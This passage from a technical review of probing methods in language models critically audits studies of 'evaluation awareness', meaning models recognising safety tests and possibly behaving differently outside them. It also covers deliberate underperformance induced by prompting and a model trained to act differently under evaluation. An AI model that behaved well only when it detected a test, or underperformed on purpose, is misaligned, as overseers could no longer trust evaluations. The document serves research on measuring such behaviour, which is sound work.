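The second method sets the activation's component along the probe's direction to zero: $h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$. The third, often called steering, adds a large enough multiple of $\hat w$ to make the probe output "plural" for a sentence with a singular subject. If the model uses the signal, "are" should become more likely. Belinkov describes an early success from 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. This barely affected the model's general performance but improved its results on sentences designed to test verb agreement.

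The expected results of these methods depend on what the probe reads. In ordinary text, a sentence with a plural noun often has a plural subject, so a probe trained on such text might read only information copied from the input that a plural noun occurred. The table gives the predictions for the "guards" and "pilot" pair.

| Intervention | Probe reads "a plural noun occurred" | Probe reads computed subject number |
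| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch the probe's direction from one sentence to the other | No effect, because both have the same value | Verb choice moves towards the source, if the model uses the signal |
| Remove the probe's direction | The two sentences still get different verbs | The difference shrinks, unless the model has the information elsewhere |
| Push the value towards "plural" | "Are" becomes more likely, if the model uses the cue | "Are" becomes more likely, if the model uses the signal |

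Steering gives the same result whether the model uses a copied signal or a computed one. Patching and removal distinguish the two only because the sentences contain the same words. If the pair were "the guard" and "the guards", all three methods would give the same results for both kinds of signal.

### Properties the task did not need

A probe may decode a property well even though the model never uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training sentence encoders for natural language inference on data in which the property could not help. For subject number, they kept only the 102,452 training pairs in which both subjects were singular, so number could not help the encoder decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They trained a second encoder on the same amount of ordinary data and probed both encoders for number. They did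 the same for the tense of the main verb and the number of the object.

These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent encoder that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | GloVe word vectors, property varied | GloVe word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
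| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference, but the starting word vectors made a large one, because GloVe vectors already reflect tense and number before any training on the task. Ravichander and colleagues made sure that no word carrying the label appeared in both the training and test data, but a probe can still use similarities between the vectors of different words, as it can with positive and negative adjectives.

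Word vectors can't fully explain the results, since the encoders with random starting vectors still scored above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the encoder had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though the "c" was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on encoders with smaller states, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant detail.

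Some plural subjects probably remained in the controlled data, because the researchers labelled subject number with an automatic parser, and this procedure agreed with the original probing labels only 87.8% of the time. The experiment shows that the probe scores of encoders trained on ordinary data would look the same if those encoders ignored number, but it doesn't show that they do ignore it.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

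Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project the activations so that this classifier can no longer read anything from them.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it scores no more than one point above always guessing the most common label.

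Removing many directions harms the model whatever those directions contain, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. If that did as much damage, they did not count the original result as evidence that the model used the signal.

The table shows word-prediction accuracy after removal from the final layer. Without removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly when it could see them and 57% to 58% when they were masked.

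| Property | Word visible: random directions removed | Word visible: property removed | Word masked: random directions removed | Word masked: property removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical dependency | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 56.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 89.7 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of named entity | 92.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
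| Start of a phrase | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a signal comes from the 12 part-of-speech tags. With the word masked, removing the tag information lowered prediction accuracy by about 24 points, compared with 2 for removing random directions. The drop was mainly in grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

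For phrase boundaries, by contrast, removing the information slightly improved prediction of visible words, even though a probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common label gives 59%). Across the six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with how much removal harmed prediction. However, six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the harm isn't comparable between properties because the number of removed directions varied from 22 to 738.

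Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT needs dependency information, but their random-removal control doesn't support this. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, and the procedure removed 738 directions when the word was visible. When the word was masked, the nominal count was 820, more than the vectors have, so nothing useful was left. Removing random directions then did exactly as much damage, so by their own rule the result is not evidence that BERT uses the information.

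A second control gave BERT the correct labels back, as extra entries in each vector, and retrained the output layer. If the removal had erased only the property, this should have restored accuracy. Accuracy on visible words returned to 97% for the 12 tags but only 74% for dependencies, so removing dependencies had also erased other information.

The effect of removing a property also depends on where it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered most of the lost information, and a probe on those layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. In the running example, removing subject number from the last token at layer 10 may achieve little if attention can copy it again from "guards" at layer 11. Removing it from every position makes this harder. Removing phrase boundaries also had its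 largest effect on masked words in the middle layers, so the results in the table show only that BERT doesn't need phrase boundaries after its final layer.

### Why removing the probe's direction is not enough

Many studies remove only the probe's own direction. *Refit the Probe* shows that this usually leaves the property in place. The experiments used small models that had to track a running state:

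- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- Bracket depth: how many brackets are open, in sequences with two kinds of bracket.
- Permutation composition: the overall rearrangement of three items after a series of swaps and rotations.

The experiment used five four-layer architectures: a transformer, two recurrent designs that predate transformers (LSTM and GRU), and two newer recurrent-style designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). Four random seeds for each task and architecture gave 60 trained models. In 58 of them, a new probe trained after the original probe's direction was removed scored within 0.02 of the original. For parity in Mamba, accuracy was 0.987 before removal and 0.988 after.

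The paper explains this with a vector that contains the same binary label twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first entry, removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second entry. The model's accuracy may drop sharply or stay the same, depending on which entry its later layers use. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$, because $y$ remains in the second entry.

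The next experiment removed up to 100 of the 128 available directions, one at a time as in amnesic probing, to make the property unreadable. The results below are for the transformer. A loss of 1 means task accuracy fell to chance.

| Task | Directions removed | Loss | Loss, random directions | Loss after 32 directions | Loss after 32 random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
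| Permutation composition | 96 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

For parity and permutations, removing a single direction had caused a drop of at most 4.9% in any architecture, which on its own would have suggested that the models did not use the signal. An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for parity in two of the same architectures. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the refitting result doesn't depend on these figures. For bracket depth, the comparison at 32 directions is more informative than the one at 100, because removing 100 random directions destroys much of the layer.

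Fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 0.71 and 0.89 on parity, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions. The removal was often incomplete in these wider models, and the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across the two models and two tasks.

A yes/no label such as subject number doesn't always require removing dozens of directions. The last section showed that a logistic probe can only guess once both classes have the same mean. Projecting out the difference between the class means, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, achieves this in one step. The probe's own direction usually differs from it because the probe also takes noise into account. If both classes have bell-shaped noise with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best probe has

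$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Suppose the two copies of the label ($y = \pm 1$) have noise with variances of 0.1 and 1. The best probe weights them 10 to 1 and is right more than 99.9% of the time. If we remove that probe's direction, a new probe is still right about 82% of the time. If we instead remove the direction (1, 1), which joins the class means, only the difference between the two entries is left. The label cancels out of that difference, so any probe is right 50% of the time.

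Training a new probe after the removal takes little compute and should be part of every such test. Even if the new probe performs at chance, the model may still encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. In one Mamba trained on parity, 23 removals brought a new probe down to 0.514, but the model still solved the task as well as before.

The layer with the best probe score isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. For bracket depth in Mamba-130M, the probe score peaked at 99.0% in the last layer, but removing the probe's direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%. The same intervention four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

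### A signal can be used without being computed

Even a large and specific effect on the output doesn't show that the model computed the property. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) reports that changing a linear encoding of subject number in BERT had predictable effects on whether BERT conjugated the verb correctly, which is good evidence that BERT uses the encoding. But the encoding begins at the subject's position in the embedding layer and reaches the verb's position only by the final layer. A word like "guards" is plural before BERT processes anything. BERT has to work out which noun is the subject, and a sentence with only one noun doesn't test that.

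Bracket depth is a similar case. Removing 32 directions eliminated 83% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, so the model depends on the signal. But depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a text classifier that counts brackets can calculate it exactly. All four attention heads in the transformer's first layer spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding brackets, and counting requires little more than that.

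*Refit the Probe* also tested for the type of the innermost open bracket, which counting cannot reveal. The test cases were matched on all bracket counts and on the last four tokens, so classifiers using only these scored exactly 0.500. A probe reached 0.961 at the third of four layers in transformers trained to predict this type, but only 0.543 in transformers trained on the same sequences to predict only depth. The type was therefore readable only when the task required it, whereas tense and number were readable in Ravichander and colleagues' encoders even when the task did not require them. In follow-up tests beyond the four-layer models, the difference between the two training tasks did not hold up once models were compared at equal task accuracy.

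An embedding baseline and an intervention together separate the cases:

| | Intervention changes the output | Intervention has no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding baseline matches the probe | The model uses something the input already showed | The input already showed the property, and there is no evidence of use |
| Embedding baseline at chance, probe succeeds | The layers made the property readable, and the model uses it | The layers made the property readable, and there is no evidence of use |

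Both tests have to use the same examples. If the baseline gets 80% of the test set right and the probe gets 95%, an intervention on the whole set may work only because of the examples the baseline already gets right. The researcher should intervene on examples where the baseline fails, such as the "guards" and "pilot" pairs. The baseline also has to cover the whole text, not just the last token.

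A change in output can also be an artifact of the intervention. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Patching in a value from a real sentence is safer than adding a large multiple of the probe's direction. Adding random vectors of the same size shows how much the output changes under any disturbance that large.

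In both sentences of the running example, the subject is the first noun, so a model could choose the verb by copying the first noun's number. The embedding baseline would still be at chance, and patching would still change the verb. To rule this out, the researcher can add sentences such as "Near the guards, the pilot probably", where the first noun is plural but the verb should be "is".

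## A worked audit: probes for evaluation awareness

A language model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and several groups have looked for it with linear probes. Their probes separate test prompts from ordinary user requests, but researchers disagree about whether the probes detect this recognition or only the surface features of benchmark questions.

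### The claim and its evidence

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, made the original case with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options yes and no. They ran every question twice, once with the letter for "yes" filled in as the answer and once with the letter for "no", and saved the activations at the answer. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two vectors for question $i$, the probe's direction is

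$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)$$

scaled to length 1. There is no fitting beyond this average. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto the direction and took the mean.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), half labelled "testing" and half "deployment". The probe's AUROC was 0.816 at the best of 80 layers. They also ran baselines on the same prompts, which scored 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. On four sets of deception tests, the probe flagged between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, which they took as a warning that such tests look artificial to models. It also flagged some real user requests that resembled benchmark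 maths problems.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, extended the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they reported how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, and found that this distance grew with model size as a power law. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not follow the trend, and pointed to reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

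Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, returned Qwen to the analysis and found no such law. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the best AUROC was 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, 0.690 at 7 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. Manek's main claim is that, in both families, the best layer is near the end of most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest ones.

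### The wording of the test prompts

All three studies used the same 400 prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier to separate the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts using counts of 725 words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, close to the figure Nguyen and colleagues reported, and word counts with shuffled labels gave 0.515. The two sets were easy to separate because the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Words such as "choice", "choices", "would", "say" and "something" pointed to testing, while "write", "message", "me", "that" and "de" pointed to deployment.

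The two text baselines that Nguyen and colleagues ran were therefore much too weak. They ruled out two shallow cues but not the vocabulary, which almost completely determines the label.

As Noël points out, however, the word counter learned from the test set's labels, which the probe never saw. The 0.993 shows how large a surface difference a direction could pick up by accident, but it isn't a fair benchmark for the probe's score.

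A word counter trained on the same questions as the probe isn't a fair baseline either, because the two versions of each question contain the same words apart from the answer letter. The most it could learn is that one letter was more often the "yes". The nearest fair comparison is a probe built the same way at layer 0.

### A best layer with nothing in it

Manek's results may already contain this comparison. The best AUROC in Qwen2.5-14B was 0.754, at a relative depth of 0.021, which corresponds to the first of the model's 48 layers (1/48 ≈ 0.021). Manek counts layers from 1 and reads the activations that enter each layer, so by these definitions the best layer is layer 0, the input to the first layer. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the best layer is one layer later.

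At layer 0, the vector at the answer is just the embedding of the letter. Suppose that "A" is the answer that affirms the test in $k$ of the $n$ questions and "B" in the others. The direction is then

$$v = \frac{k(e_A - e_B) + (n-k)(e_B - e_A)}{n} = \frac{2k-n}{n}\,(e_A - e_B)$$

After scaling, only the difference between the embeddings of "A" and "B" remains, regardless of what the questions were about. If each letter is right exactly half the time, $v$ is zero and the scaling only magnifies rounding errors. Projecting a prompt onto this direction and averaging gives each word a fixed value that depends on whether its vector lies closer to "A" or to "B". These values carry no information about evaluation, but they would have produced the highest score of any layer.

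Manek suggests that larger models may encode the evaluation context more abstractly and make it accessible from earlier layers. This explanation can't hold at layer 0, because no layer has run yet. If the layer count is off by one, the model has completed only one round of attention, which allows little abstraction. Chaudhary and colleagues found similarly early peaks, at layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-32B and layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B, and treated them as anomalies.

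### How well a meaningless direction scores

To find out how much of the published scores depends on the probe's content, Noël randomly flipped the sign of $a_i - b_i$ for each of the contrastive questions Manek had released. The questions, tokens, averaging and choice of layer stayed the same, but the resulting direction no longer distinguished "yes, this is a test" from "no". This adapts control tasks to a probe that isn't trained.

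Such directions score well above chance, partly because of the statistic. The distance from 0.5 gives a direction as much credit for ranking the prompts backwards as for ranking them correctly. Taking the best layer then picks the luckiest of many tries. As a rough model, suppose that the AUROC of a meaningless direction varies around 0.5 with standard deviation $s$, and that $k$ layers give independent results. The probability that the best distance is at most $t$ is

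$$P(\text{best} \le t) = \left[\,2\Phi(t/s) - 1\,\right]^k$$

With $s = 0.12$, the median distance is 0.08 for one layer, 0.17 for four layers and 0.22 for ten. A typical meaningless direction would therefore have a best AUROC of 0.67 across four layers or 0.72 across ten. A model with 28 layers offers fewer than 28 independent tries because neighbouring layers give similar results.

The value of 0.12 is about what Noël's random directions imply, since their average AUROC at a single layer was 0.599 after flipping the backward rankings. They do so well because the two kinds of prompt differ in so many ways. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means, $\Sigma$ the covariance within a class and $d$ the number of entries in each vector. Along a random direction, the squared distance between the means averages $|\delta|^2/d$ and the variance averages $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The dimension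 cancels, and the separation is roughly

$$d'^2 \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

A large gap in format and vocabulary makes $|\delta|$ large, so most directions capture some of that gap. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570, somewhat below the observed 0.599, so it explains the result only approximately.

This also explains why the 0.517 that Nguyen and colleagues got from random directions is not reassuring. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and a random draw is about equally likely to give either. An average over many draws will therefore be close to 0.5 even if each direction separates the classes well, and a single draw shows very little. They also tested the random probes only at the layer they had already chosen for the real probe.

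Noël compared the scores of the meaningless, sign-flipped directions with Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code contains two prompt formats, with no record of which produced the published scores, so Noël made eight comparisons. The sign-flipped directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores and exceeded them in two cases. Both cases involved the 7-billion-parameter model, for which the published distance was 0.190 and the sign-flipped directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

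For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was two standard deviations above the floor of 0.148 in one format, but barely above the floor of 0.206 in the other. None of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above its floor in both formats. The scores therefore aren't evidence that the activations contain a signal. Noël does not conclude that the activations contain no signal, and a failure to clear a high floor can't show that.

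### Different framings, opposite trends

The disagreement between Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek about model size may come from the choice of prompts. Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, and put the same task text after each. Each pairing of an evaluation introduction with a deployment introduction gives a probe direction, for 36 in all. Noël scored each direction on the usual 400 prompts in four Qwen2.5 models.

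The three directions below use the same evaluation framing, a trial under human supervision, and differ only in their deployment framing. The scores are distances from 0.5 at the best layer.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
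| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the third would report that they are less aware. Across all 36 directions, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

When Noël split the 400 prompts in half and calculated each framing's trend on each half, the two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78. The differences in trend therefore come mostly from the framings rather than the sample of test prompts, even though a correlation over four models is normally too noisy to interpret. Chaudhary and colleagues had seen a smaller sign of this problem when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates and got a much higher peak with the default one.

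Model identity accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in Noël's Qwen2.5 scores, compared with 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. More test prompts would hardly make the rankings more reliable, because the models' order changes with the framing. Noël estimates that ranking the Qwen2.5 models reliably would take about nine framings, even assuming that the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

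The correlation behind the scaling claim remains positive after the one correction Noël could apply. Subtracting the part of each score that comes from choosing the best layer lowers the correlation with size from 0.600 to 0.561. With 15 models, the 95% interval around 0.561 runs from about 0.07 to 0.83, even if we count models from the same family as independent. This evidence is too weak to call the scaling predictable, and nobody has compared these 15 models with meaningless directions. But most framings showed a positive trend in each of the three families Noël tested (58%, 67% and 83%), which gives the claim a little independent support.

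Manek's claim about depth is less well supported. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model in the median case and 83% in the worst. Manek's reported shift in Qwen, from a depth of 0.97 at 3 billion parameters to 0.02 at 14 billion, is larger than both, so resampling may not explain all of it. But the direction at or next to layer 0 is built from two answer letters, so a peak there can't show where a model represents evaluation.

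### Rewriting user requests as benchmark questions

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the suspicion about format by pairing each format with each context, as in the earlier example about doctors and medical advice. She trained two logistic probes on the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and casual user requests, and the second on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of each kind that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

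| Format and context | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark, evaluation | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual, evaluation | First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Casual, deployment | ShareGPT user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Benchmark, deployment | ShareGPT requests rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe clearly tracks format. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as evaluations, but almost none of the requests that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in an academic tone without changing their structure. This fits what Nguyen and colleagues noticed about maths questions from users.

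Llama may still have some sense of being tested. A person who received a user's request as a four-option multiple-choice question would probably suspect a test. Format is evidence about context, so a model that inferred it was being tested would also react to the rewritten requests. The 94.5% result shows that a standard probe can't distinguish such a model from one that only registers the layout.

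Devbunova reads the last column as a successful repair, in which the probe learns context once the training data separate it from format. I think this goes too far. Each of the four kinds of prompt comes from its own source, and the probe was tested on a random 20% of the same data. Let $\mu_s$ be the average activation for source $s$ and $y_s$ its label. A probe that only recognises sources needs weights that satisfy

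$$w^\top\mu_s + b = y_s \qquad \text{for } s = 1, \dots, 4$$

These four equations have 4,097 unknowns, so they almost always have a solution, whichever sources are labeled "evaluation". If the prompts from each source lie close enough to their average, the probe will classify them almost perfectly without representing context.

The casual evaluation prompts suggest that something like this happened. They come from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues, but Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue. The opening line of an everyday conversation gives a reader, or a model, no reason to suspect a test. The standard probe classified none of these lines as evaluations, which seems right. The second probe classified all of them as evaluations, most likely because it had learned what MuTual dialogues look like. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because she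 matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the ShareGPT requests.

Other details of the test may have made the labels easier to predict. The rewritten requests began as ShareGPT prompts, so a random split can put an original in the training set and its rewrite in the test set, both labelled "deployment". The rewrites also share DeepSeek's style, which the real benchmark questions lack. The test set for this cell was probably small, since the error rates of 4.8%, 6.0% and 7.2% at different layers match 4, 5 and 6 mistakes in 83 prompts.

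Several checks could show what the second probe learned:

- Train a word-count and a character-sequence classifier on the same four cells, keeping each original request on the same side of the split as its rewrite. If they also get nearly everything right, the probe's accuracy needs no contribution from Llama.
- Relabel the sources so that benchmark evaluations and casual deployments form one class and the other two form the second. If the probe does just as well with these labels, its accuracy only shows that it can tell the sources apart.
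- Test on sources that the probe has never seen, such as user requests from WildChat, lines from another dialogue benchmark and rewrites by another model. DeepSeek-V3 should also rewrite the real benchmark questions, so that its style occurs in both classes.

The last check matters most. A probe that only detects sources wouldn't be expected to classify text from new sources correctly, so if the probe succeeded there while the text classifiers failed, Devbunova's reading would be much more convincing. Probing the average layer-0 vector would also help, because her results start at layer 8 and barely change up to layer 31, so it isn't clear that performance rose at all inside the model.

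### Sixteen matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, controlled the other half of the experiment by building their direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, length and style. One prompt in each pair has a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other has one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then tested whether the direction separated WildChat requests from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models.

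They acknowledge that the test prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. The matching does keep style out of the direction's construction. It doesn't keep style out of the result, because the average gap between the two groups' scores is

$$\hat v^\top(\mu_{\text{MASK}} - \mu_{\text{WildChat}})$$

Role-played dilemmas differ from ordinary chat in many ways, and any overlap between $\hat v$ and those differences contributes to this gap. Devbunova controlled the wording of some test prompts but let the sources vary. Heidari and colleagues matched the training pairs but did not control the test. A convincing study needs both matched training pairs and a controlled test.

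Their control with random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. As before, the average has to be close to 0.5. The small spread they report would be better evidence if each run used a single random direction, not an average of several. A more direct comparison would pick the best layer for each random direction, as they did for the real one.

The result for Nemotron-49B is harder to reconcile with a general signal of being tested. At the last token, the direction worked only in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8. Averaged over all tokens, it also separated the prompts in the middle layers, but backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.3. Heidari and colleagues had set the orientation using GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and it reversed on MASK. If the direction measured whether the model was being tested, all three benchmarks should fall on the same side of WildChat.

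They also checked whether the probe's score predicted what the models said. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated how strongly each response showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3. The correlation between this rating and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. But at least 93.9% of the responses were rated 0, so there was very little variation to predict.

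Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, but only by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. This shows that the direction can influence what a model says about being tested, but it is weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction, since a vector made from sentences about an AI evaluator may simply make the model mention evaluators.

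Nguyen and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour rather than what it said. They prompted Llama to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence saying the model was now deployed recovered 83%. But the original prompt also told Llama to get as many answers wrong as possible, and it could follow that instruction without recognising that it was being tested.

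Heidari and colleagues reused the 16 pairs from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). According to Devbunova's summary, Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to act differently under evaluation and found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Because they had trained the behaviour in, the result doesn't show whether ordinary models use such a signal.

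### A graded verdict

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear directions separate benchmark prompts from user requests | Shown | Several groups found it in many models, though word counts do it almost perfectly on the usual test set |
| The AUROC measures how strongly a model represents being tested | Unsupported | Meaningless directions come close to the published scores or exceed them |
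| Larger models score higher | Weakly supported | The trend survives one correction, but its sign depends on the framing |
| The best layer moves earlier as models grow | Unsupported | The best layer is unstable, and one peak appears to be layer 0 |
| Training on crossed data yields a probe for context | Untested | The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts |
| Models use a general representation of being tested | Partly tested | Steering has changed what some models say and do, but this does not show that one signal covers different kinds of test |

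In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) probe snippets of a model's own reasoning that show awareness of a test or a lack of it, which avoids the contrast between benchmarks and chat. The probes correctly classified 92.7% to 95.4% of held-out snippets. Unlike the claims above, this result concerns awareness expressed in the model's reasoning. A classifier that only counts words might do nearly as well, because the label depends on what the snippet says. Abdelnabi and Salem also used the probes to steer the models, which changed how readily they complied with harmful requests. This links the probe direction to behaviour, even if the probes' accuracy comes from wording.

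The untested claims are worth pursuing, but matching the prompts ever more closely won't settle them. If a test and a real request had indistinguishable text, no probe could tell them apart, because the model sees only the text. A model can recognise a test only through cues such as its format, an implausible scenario or a mention of grading. A better experiment would keep the format constant, train a probe on one cue, such as implausible scenarios, and check whether it also detects another, such as mentions of grading. If it did, that would suggest the model combines different cues into one signal. The researcher could then change that signal and see whether the model behaves differently.

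Noël's directions are weak evidence that such a signal exists. Directions built from different framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where unrelated directions would be close to 0, and about 27% of their variance was common to all 36. The common part could be a general representation of being tested, or it could come from words about users, monitoring and grading that recur throughout the framings.
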